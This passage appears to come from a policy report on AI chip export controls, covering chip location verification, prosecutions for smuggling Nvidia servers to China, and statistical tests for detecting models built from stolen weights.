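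d ≤ 200 × t / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 km from the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. If the chip spent 5 milliseconds signing its reply, that would add 500 km to the radius. Radio links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious investigator might use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond. This would raise the limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km.

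Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Johor and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. The nearest part of China likely to have a data centre is the island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan, because even light travelling through air could not make the round trip in that time. If the chip and landmark were instead in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive in well under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, and a little ordinary network delay would make the test inconclusive.

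A slow reply proves very little. If the chip that is supposed to be in Johor takes 40 milliseconds to reply, it could be in China, or it could be in Johor behind a congested network. Adding more landmarks helps, because the chip must lie within every circle they produce, but each circle gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from a landmark. To place a chip in China, an investigator would need a fast reply to a server in or near China, which a smuggler has no reason to allow.

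So the method is much better at clearing chips than at incriminating anyone. That is still useful for deterrence. Baliga and colleagues found that reducing false alarms always helps, and inspectors who can rule out most data centres have more time for the rest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly finds timed replies more cost-effective than physical inspections, and recommends combining them with a small number of inspections.

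The test also assumes that the key is still inside the right chip. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank behind the 2022 laboratory proposal, concedes that software or firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but says such hardware would need much more research. It supports the software version partly because a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. The foundation is an advocate, but its argument is reasonable, because each additional chip a smuggler has to disguise is another chance to make a mistake. Engineers have already demonstrated the approach on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

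### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a system of this kind, though it originally marketed the software as a way to help data centres keep their chips running efficiently. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service, later named Fleet Intelligence. The day before, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) had reported that the company was privately demonstrating software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

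The customer installs a small program on each server. It reads the chips' power use, temperature, workload, memory errors, network connections, and driver and firmware versions, and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service. The customer can view an inventory of its chips across all its sites. The program can't change anything on the server, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects. The program finds a chip's location by measuring the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Chinascope compares this method's accuracy to that of ordinary internet location services, so it is better suited to identifying a country than a building.

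The service also runs attestation daily or on demand, but only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Nvidia's technical description. It can monitor the older Hopper generation but not attest it. This is a serious gap for investigators because Hopper includes the H200 and the H100, which vendors have openly sold at a market in Shenzhen. The H100 demonstration suggests that the limit is in the service, not the chip, so Nvidia may be able to close the gap.

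At first, a customer with something to hide could choose not to install Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia promised to require it for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software is supposed to let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia also said it would continue its own inspections at customers' sites. Huang had long denied that there was any evidence of diversion, but he told the senators that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, and he offered Fleet Intelligence as part of the remedy.

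The service covers just over 100,000 chips. For comparison, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for cloud companies that refuse. The prospect of getting customers approved for chips may be a more effective incentive. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would certainly adopt the software if it helped with such approvals.

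That incentive works on companies that want to keep buying chips openly. A shell company that imports servers into Malaysia, relabels them and disappears is not a neocloud and has no future approvals to lose. The requirement will probably make it harder to divert chips from established cloud companies but have little effect on smugglers who use shell companies.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Chinese officials objected before any of this software was on sale. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

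In a statement covered by Export Compliance Daily (2025), Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could exploit them too. Critics have compared location checks to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s designed to give the government access to users' communications.

Fleet Intelligence differs from a kill switch, which would let someone else disable the chip. It only reports on the chip, through a program that the owner installed and can read. But even a Chinese buyer who doesn't believe there is a hidden switch may dislike sending an American company regular reports on where its chips are. If enough lawful customers feel that way, some will buy from Huawei instead, and Nvidia will have no record of those chips.

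### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in May 2025 would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". He told MIT Technology Review that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The launch of Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe.

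The bill has become more flexible since then. The text proposed by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. Any of the following could qualify:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular assurances that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips or another entity that the department trusts
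- timed replies to a landmark server
- another method that gives the department significant confidence

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The text does not require it to demand a kill switch, geofencing (software that restricts a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the chip for location checks. This addresses some of Nvidia's security objections, but the tamper-proof hardware that some experts favour would remain optional.

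A less prominent provision may be the most valuable for attribution. It would let the department keep a record of every covered chip exported, with its location and current user, and require anyone involved in making, selling or shipping the chips to supply the information. This would give investigators a reference library that extends past the first sale, which neither Nvidia nor the server makers can provide alone. The library would depend on honest reports from the people in the supply chain, and someone would have to keep it up to date. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

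The bill is not yet law. A House committee approved it 42–0, according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Bill Huizenga's office, and by November 2026 the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill. On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass that package, but it has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century. Foster plans to go further next year by proposing that advanced chips must verify a licence before they can connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would be deterrence by denial, since a smuggled chip might be unusable.

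### When a chip stops reporting

A smuggler is unlikely to let a diverted chip report from Shenzhen, so investigators will more often find that a chip has stopped reporting. This is almost no evidence of diversion if the scheme is voluntary, because the owner never agreed to report. It is stronger evidence if reporting is compulsory, but chips also stop reporting because they are broken, in storage, under repair or cut off from the internet for security.

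Suppose, with invented numbers, that smugglers have diverted 100 of 10,000 monitored chips, and that all 100 are silent. If 5 percent of the other 9,900 are silent for innocent reasons, that adds 495 silent chips, and any given silent chip has only a 17 percent chance of having been diverted. If owners then get a month to fix the problem and only 20 of those 495 stay silent, the chance that a still-silent chip was diverted rises to 83 percent.

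Huizenga's text allows for this kind of follow-up, since the final rule may require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. A single chip that stops reporting in a busy data centre is probably faulty, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for 2,000 chips that stop together a week after delivery. The last successful report also gives investigators a date, a rough location and a customer to start with.

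A figure of 83 percent is a good reason to send an inspector, but even a figure that high doesn't prove a crime, and punishing an owner for diversion on that basis would be unfair. If the owner won't let the inspector in, a supplier can stop selling without proving where the chips went, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed after Nvidia staff were not allowed to open certain boxes. A compulsory scheme would make this easier by making prolonged silence a violation, with a penalty that doesn't depend on tracing the chip.

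### Inferring the chip from a model's answers

All of these checks need the chip itself or its owner's cooperation. The 2022 proposal for forensic laboratories also suggested fingerprinting the chips that run finished models. Researchers have since shown that a model's output carries traces of the hardware.

The traces come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the result. If a machine keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Different chips and software split up the same calculation differently, which leaves small but consistent differences in the model's numbers.

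Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, used these differences to identify the type of GPU running a model. With full access to the model, they could tell GPUs apart with 83.9 to 100 percent accuracy. When they could only send inputs and see the outputs, as an outside investigator would, their accuracy was at best about three times that of random guessing. With ten equally likely types of chip, that would mean being right about 30 percent of the time.

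This is far too weak to support an accusation, and higher accuracy would not entirely solve the problem. The method identifies only the type of chip, so it can't connect a model to a particular shipment. It also doesn't show where the chip is or whether its user broke any rule. The result could still be a useful lead if a company says it uses only Chinese hardware, because investigators would know to check that claim against its purchase records.

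## How investigators trace a diverted shipment

Identifying a chip doesn't show how it reached China or who sent it there. To find that out, American investigators have mostly used the same methods they use for other smuggled goods. They compare paperwork with payments, read messages, watch warehouses and persuade people to talk. The Justice and Commerce Departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Most public information about these cases comes from prosecutors, and several defendants deny the charges.

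### Paperwork and payments

An export leaves records with several companies. The buyer sends a purchase order and usually certifies who will use the goods, the seller issues an invoice, and the carrier issues a bill of lading, which lists the cargo and its recipient. Banks record the payments. Exporters must also file an electronic declaration with the government if the goods are worth $2,500 or more or need a licence, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement from the Texas smuggling case. A smuggler can falsify any of these records, but the false version has to match records that other people hold.

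In the case against ALX Solutions, an American company, the payments didn't match the shipping papers. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025), prosecutors found at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, none of which paid ALX. The money came from businesses in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

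Freight companies move other people's goods, so it's normal that they didn't pay for the chips, but it means the real customer was someone else. A payment from China is mainly useful for identifying whose bank and customs records to examine next, since it doesn't prove that the chips went there. ALX allegedly exported chips from October 2022 to July 2025, so nearly three years of such payments had accumulated by then.

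### The Super Micro case

The largest case by value concerns servers from Super Micro. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Wally Liaw, its co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker whom the prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian business, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, where brokers already had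 customers for them.

Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of the servers Company-1 bought went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about a fifth of the roughly $2.5 billion worth it bought in 2024 and 2025, which news reports often give as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors also allege that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole scheme, so the true figure is probably well above $510 million, but they have not publicly accounted for the rest of the servers.

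The first doubts that prosecutors describe arose inside Super Micro. As Company-1's orders grew, the compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

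The compliance team sensibly asked whether the customer had somewhere to run $2.5 billion worth of servers, but a lease supplied by the customer is poor evidence that it did. The landlord could have confirmed whether the lease was real, and an electricity company could have confirmed whether the building had anywhere near enough power.

The defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message in transit, but anyone in the conversation can show it to investigators later. The messages matter because shipping records alone could make Liaw and Chang look like salesmen whom a customer had deceived.

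### Dummy servers and end-use checks

An end-use check is an inspection to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Company-1 allegedly prepared for two inspections by filling warehouses with non-working replica servers.

The first inspection was Super Micro's own audit in August 2025. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. One auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

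The second was a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Just before it, on December 18, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

Attestation would have exposed the swapped stickers, and so would an attempt to switch on one of the servers. An inspector wouldn't have had to test many of them. If a fraction f of the servers is fake and the inspector tests k of them at random, the chance of missing every fake is about

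(1 − f)^k

If one server in ten is fake, testing 29 gives the inspector a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If nearly all of them are fake, as prosecutors allege here, testing one would probably be enough. But the inspector has to choose the sample, and the warehouse needs enough power to run a server.

Investigators can also get the seller's records before visiting, so that they don't have to rely on the buyer's. In the separate investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore's police the following month.

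In the Super Micro case, the footage may help prosecutors more than a successful inspection would have. Inspectors who found an empty warehouse would have established that the servers were missing, but Company-1 could have blamed thieves or a dishonest shipping company. A video of a broker moving stickers identifies a person and is very hard to explain innocently.

Super Micro's internal reviews were less revealing. In 2024 a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. The timing in Liaw's court records indicates that the alleged scheme was already running (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Such a small sample could easily miss a diversion. If one transaction in 20 were a diversion, a random sample of 11 would include none of them 57 percent of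 the time. Forged papers would make a miss more likely, because the reviewer might not recognise a diversion that was in the sample.

A second internal investigation ended in August 2026. It covered the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers, and found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling. Super Micro disciplined or dismissed several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies. It published few details, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the investigation was.

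### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12, 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, citing the indictment, reports that the scheme began around October 2023. If so, it ran for more than two years before the December 2025 inspection.

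Sun's plea settles his own guilt, but it does not prove that Liaw or Chang took part, or that prosecutors have the right figure for the servers. The plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He will not be sentenced until September 2027, so he has an incentive to help them until then. A jury will want to know whether the messages, orders and footage support his testimony.

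Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena and argued that the company's documents could help the defence. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that Liaw is now due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, according to prosecutors, and remains at large.

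The final user is also in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers went through a company in Thailand to the Chinese technology firm Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving them.

Investigators are still collecting records. The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reports that prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness for information about the alleged diversion of Super Micro's products. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the country's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation. Super Micro says it has been responsive. A server's route can cross four or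 five jurisdictions, and an investigator in one may have no power to demand records from the next.

### Inside Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper is the Texas investigation of the ring that allegedly put a fake brand name on Nvidia chips. It produced a more detailed public account of tracing than the Super Micro case, because Fox's statement describes what agents did almost day by day.

Payment records revealed one of the customers. Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman, was buying chips from Lenovo through a shell company. On January 15, 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired the shell company $1.5 million, according to court documents found by The Wire China. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as the deposit on a $55.6 million order. He had told Lenovo that an AI company in Thailand would use the first batch.

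On May 10, 2025, a representative of an American logistics company told agents that 14 pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse and that 26 more were on the way. Two days later an undercover agent went there and watched two men cover Nvidia's labels. When the agent asked in Mandarin why, one replied that it was for "export purposes".

Agents then removed the goods without announcing that the government had them. The ring concluded that the undercover agent was a thief and offered $1 million to get the chips back. Before paying, it sent six people to check the goods, at least four of whom worked for a Virginia data-centre company run by Benlin Yuan. They brought an inventory and photographs of the boards before and after relabelling. The inspection gave agents a list of the disguised goods and the names of people connected to them. The ring then wired the $1 million to a bank account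 that the government had set up.

Export declarations revealed more of the route. A New York shipping company had been declaring "adapters" bound for an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport and leaving the export-control classification blank. Agents visited the supposed seller's Colorado address and found a shared office where nobody had heard of the seller. The same address was on the packing list for a separate load of 85 Nvidia chips, which linked the two sets of shipments.

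Agents knew about the 85 chips because one of Yuan's employees was helping them. The employee photographed the boxes, kept the Nvidia labels that the ring had asked him to remove, and sent agents a copy of the bill of lading. Agents followed the chips from Virginia to a warehouse in New Jersey and detained them before they could be flown to Taiwan.

Yuan and the others discussed in group chats how to explain the seized goods. One planning document described the goods' supposed owner as "a shell company that cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny". It also contained a warning that naming a certain Singapore company as the seller might lead investigators to that company's records in SWIFT, the international bank messaging system. When the government detained the goods, one member wrote "dissolve this group chat", but agents have the messages.

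Hsu has pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. Yuan has pleaded not guilty, and so has Fanyue Gong, whom prosecutors accuse of organising the relabelling. Fox's statement only had to establish probable cause for a charge, a much lower standard than a jury will apply.

### Three other cases

Prosecutors in Florida have charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond and two others. Raymond's company, an Alabama hardware distributor, allegedly bought restricted equipment legally and sold it to Janford Realtor, a Tampa business that Ho controlled. A realtor is an unusual buyer of AI processors, and Janford had never completed a property deal. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* also reports $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. According to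 The Edge Singapore, prosecutors say 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement stopped two later exports.

Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, was arrested on October 1, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* describes how servers worth more than $300 million were allegedly routed through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false paperwork about their destination. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology. The arrest came at least 21 months after the alleged smuggling ended.

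Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people on August 24, 2026, over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 reached China. Taiwan's Coast Guard seized the other 56 in May, so prosecutors have some of the machines as well as the paperwork. One defendant is an Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors call the "core figure" in the network. Nvidia investigated and found no indication that its employee knew of the alleged diversion, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Prosecutors charged the manager with forgery and breach of trust because Taiwan has not yet aligned its export rules with American ones.

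| Case | What first drew suspicion | Length of the alleged scheme | Final user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Compliance staff questioned an important customer's growing orders | October 2023 to December 2025, including the cover-up | Disputed; press reports name Alibaba, which denies it |
| Gatekeeper | Unclear; agents stopped a shipment in February 2025 and received a tip in May | November 2023 to mid-2025; Hsu joined in October 2024 | Unclear; Fortune Global bought some of the chips |
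| Florida | Unclear | Completed exports ran from October 2024 to January 2025 | Unclear |
| Lui | Unclear | 2023 to 2024 | The Chinese government, among others, according to American authorities |
| Taiwan | Unclear; the Coast Guard's seizure came before the manager's arrest | Unclear | Unclear |

The gaps in the second column matter for deterrence. If most cases begin with a tip, the chance of being caught depends largely on how many people know about a scheme and how willing they are to report it. If most begin with a customs search or a suspicious bank transfer, better data could raise that chance. Authorities have good reasons to protect their sources, but their silence makes it hard to tell which method finds the most smugglers.

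The last column is also weak. Fortune Global is a logistics company, so it probably wanted the chips for someone else. Even "the Chinese government" could mean anything from a weapons laboratory to a provincial weather office. Investigators have been much better at identifying the people who bought and shipped the chips than the people who meant to use them.

### Tracing through public records

Reporters have sometimes got closer to the final user without any power to search or subpoena. In late 2026 The New York Times traced nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. According to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*, the newspaper matched serial numbers in Chinese regulatory filings with the records of two manufacturers, Super Micro and Taiwan's Gigabyte. Most of the servers held H100 or H200 chips, but 28 had chips from the newer Blackwell generation, which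 the United States bars companies from exporting to China. A company listed in Shanghai had bought those 28 servers from a Chinese supplier for nearly $15 million.

The serial numbers make this much stronger evidence than a procurement notice that mentions only a type of chip, because investigators can trace each one to a particular machine and its first sale. Gigabyte's warranties on most of the H100 and H200 servers began between March 2024 and August 2025, before Washington allowed licensed H200 exports to China. But a warranty date doesn't show when a server crossed the border, and the arrival dates are unclear.

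Dates matter less for the Blackwell servers because no licence was available for them. If the filings are accurate, someone probably broke American export rules. It is still unclear how the Chinese supplier got the servers, so the culprit could be the supplier, an earlier reseller or the manufacturer's first customer. Confirming a serial number in a filing also requires inspecting the machine.

The Wire China used public records to investigate who was behind Fortune Global. On paper, one individual owns the company. But its website was registered with an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and a supplier's regulatory filings described Fortune Global as a Shengda subsidiary. That is good evidence of a connection, though it doesn't prove who gave the orders. After The Wire China contacted Shengda, Fortune Global's website and the English version of Shengda's website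 disappeared, so investigators who rely on public records should save copies before they ask questions.

### What a laboratory could have added

Fox's statement describes interviews, undercover visits, shipping records, payments and messages, but no laboratory work. Agents identified most of the seized goods from labels, packaging and the ring's own inventory.

Agents couldn't identify the part or model of 23 Nvidia baseboards (circuit boards that each hold several GPUs) in the $30.3 million seizure because someone had altered the labels. They also couldn't determine the export classification of 14 boxes of H200 chips because they didn't know the exact specifications. Both entries were still in the statement six months after the seizure.

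A technical examination would probably have identified the 23 baseboards from the serial numbers stored in their firmware. Nvidia's records could then have shown which computer maker first bought them, which might have exposed another seller. The warehouse held very little paperwork: one invoice naming an Australian buyer, and two bills of lading, found in discarded packaging, that named a retailer in Massachusetts. Without serial numbers, agents had no easy way to tell which of the other goods came from the same sources.

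Such an examination would have been less useful for proving who was responsible. The serial numbers could not have shown that Yuan knew where the chips were going, but a message telling him to keep China out of the conversation is direct evidence that he did. In the Super Micro case, a simple electronic test could have exposed the dummies months earlier, but a laboratory cannot examine the servers already in China.

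Prosecutors also need evidence that a court will accept. EconoTimes notes that a judge has excluded key evidence in one of the five American cases it reviewed. Careful laboratory work could partly make up for losing a witness or a set of messages, if investigators can document who has handled the chips since the seizure.

Informants may be a better investment for finding shipments in the first place. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told The Wire China that someone had reported the Gatekeeper shipment "out of the goodness of their heart". He favours a bill to encourage more people to report export violations, and wants BIS to be able to pay them a share of the resulting penalty. A warehouse worker who sees someone removing Nvidia labels from boxes can alert agents while the chips are still in New Jersey.

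## How to test whether a model came from stolen weights

A file of model weights has no serial number, and a thief can rename it, train it further or run it behind a website. Investigators who suspect a company of using stolen weights therefore have to compare the company's model with the original. A provenance test does this statistically. It starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the suspect model was trained independently, and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it.

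The test measures how similar the two models are and calculates a p-value, the probability that an independent model would look at least that similar. A p-value of 0.001 means about one independent model in 1,000 would look that similar. It does not mean the suspect is 99.9 percent likely to be a copy, because that probability also depends on how many models the investigators tested and what other grounds for suspicion they had.

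Rejecting the null hypothesis that two models are independent doesn't always prove that someone copied weights. A descendant is a model made by altering the original's weights, for example by fine-tuning (training it further for a particular purpose), pruning (setting less important weights to zero) or quantising (storing the weights less precisely). A distilled model, which is trained to imitate the original's outputs, isn't a descendant, but it isn't independent of the original either. A test that compares only behaviour may therefore flag both descendants and distilled models.

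The choice of test depends on what investigators can access. If the suspect model's owner has published the weights, or a court has ordered the owner to hand them over, investigators can compare the files directly. If the owner only offers an interface, investigators can send the model prompts and study its answers. Sometimes they have only text that the model may have written, such as posts from a social media account.

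### Comparing two sets of weights

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a test that separates descendants from distilled models. It relies on the way language models are built, as a stack of blocks. Each block receives a list of numbers, calculates a correction and adds the correction to the list. The test works as follows:

1. Multiply the matrix (grid) of weights at the block's exit by the one at its entrance. This gives a square matrix M with d rows, where d is the length of the list.
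2. Remove the part that trained models have in common. Training tends to produce large numbers of the same sign along the diagonal of M, so the test subtracts the diagonal's average from each diagonal entry.
3. Compare what is left of each block in one model with what is left of each block in the other. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones.
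4. Pair up the blocks so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and average it over the pairs. This average is the lineage score.
5. Calculate the same score for several models that other people trained independently. Call the suspect related only if it scores higher than all of them.

Without step 2, two unrelated models can look alike. Suppose one model's M has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −5), and an unrelated model's M has the rows (−3, −2) and (0, −5). Their cosine similarity is 0.88. Both diagonals average −4. Subtracting that average from each diagonal entry leaves (1, 1) and (0, −1) in the first model and (1, −2) and (0, −1) in the second, which reduces the similarity to 0.

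Thakur and Khoury tried the test on small language models with about 30 million parameters (weights). Every descendant scored at least 0.855, while no distilled or independent model scored above 0.004. They then compared Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, with ten public models. Two fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336. The highest score among seven independent models of similar design was 0.0004.

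The gap is enormous, but the formal p-value isn't impressive. If a suspect scores higher than n independent models, this method can only show that

p ≤ 1 / (n + 1)

With seven independent models, the limit on the probability of coincidence is 1/8, or 12.5 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would require 99 independent models of the same depth and width, and there may be none for a secret frontier model. The scores are so far apart that coincidence looks far less likely than 12.5 percent, but any smaller figure depends on assuming how unrelated models' scores vary.

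Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, avoid the need for a large collection of models. They start with the two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word or word fragment, and calculate the rotation that best lines up one set with the other. Descendants need almost no rotation, apart from a possible reordering of the numbers, whereas the rotation between unrelated models should be random. If T measures how close the rotation is to a plain reordering, on a scale that goes up to d, the p-value is roughly

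p = d! × exp(−T² / 2)

where d! is the number of possible reorderings. For a model with d = 4,096, a T of only a tenth of the maximum gives a p-value of about 1 in 10 to the power of 23,000.

A number like that rules out chance but not other mistakes, such as a mislabelled file. Developers can also fail the test without copying each other. Training begins from random numbers, and Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they began from the same ones. Finished models keep traces of those numbers. In November 2026, a research group used these traces to infer which chips had produced six Chinese models' weights, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

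Thakur and Khoury's score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. An accused company could claim that its accuser was the copier. Settling that would require dated training records or backups.

### Questioning a model through its interface

A company that sells access to a stolen model has no reason to hand over the weights. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) instead look for a fingerprint, a feature that a model acquires in ordinary training and its descendants tend to keep. Their fingerprint consists of unusual wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Scholars similarly use inherited errors to work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied from.

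The owner asks its own model 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions, repeating each one several times with the answer options in a different order. The owner keeps a question only if the model picks the same wrong answer in almost every order, prefers it by a wide margin, and an unrelated model would rarely pick it. The best 40 questions become the fingerprint. The owner then asks the suspect model these questions, with the options in every order, and counts how often it makes the same mistakes.

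In one example, the original was Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. A fine-tuned descendant agreed with it on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model agreed on 10, as expected from guessing among four options. Choosing the questions carefully made the two models much easier to tell apart. With 40 random questions, the descendant agreed on 32 and the other model on 21.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With the threshold set to pass 1 percent of unrelated pairs, the test identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs, or about 86 of 98, with six or seven false matches among the 672 unrelated pairs. Checking a suspect model took 38 seconds. The related models included some distilled ones, so a match is weaker evidence of copied weights than a high lineage score. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the test as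 the sole basis for an accusation.

Results like these can depend heavily on the test conditions. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a fingerprint from about 300 prompts that each make the original model slightly favour one of two words. A descendant should favour the same word. In their own experiments, with around 700 altered models, the method caught 81 to 98 percent of descendants and wrongly flagged at most 1.5 percent of other models, even when the interface returned only text. In Zhang and colleagues' retest, it caught 7 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and its overall ranking of pairs was close to chance.

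Zhang and colleagues blame much of the rival methods' poor performance on a formatting mismatch. They built many of the fingerprints with plain text but queried the suspect models through chat software, which adds instructions to each message. They had an interest in the rival methods doing badly, but an investigator would probably have to query a real suspect model through chat software too. When they removed the mismatch, one rival method ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma did, though Stemma still caught more descendants at the 1 percent threshold. An error rate from one laboratory should therefore carry little weight until someone else has repeated the test under the conditions of the actual case.

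### Using the order of the training data

Models trained on similar data can behave alike without sharing any weights. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that some independent models behaved more like each other than like their own descendants. They therefore test for traces of the random order in which the owner's model saw its training examples, which an independent developer could not reproduce by accident.

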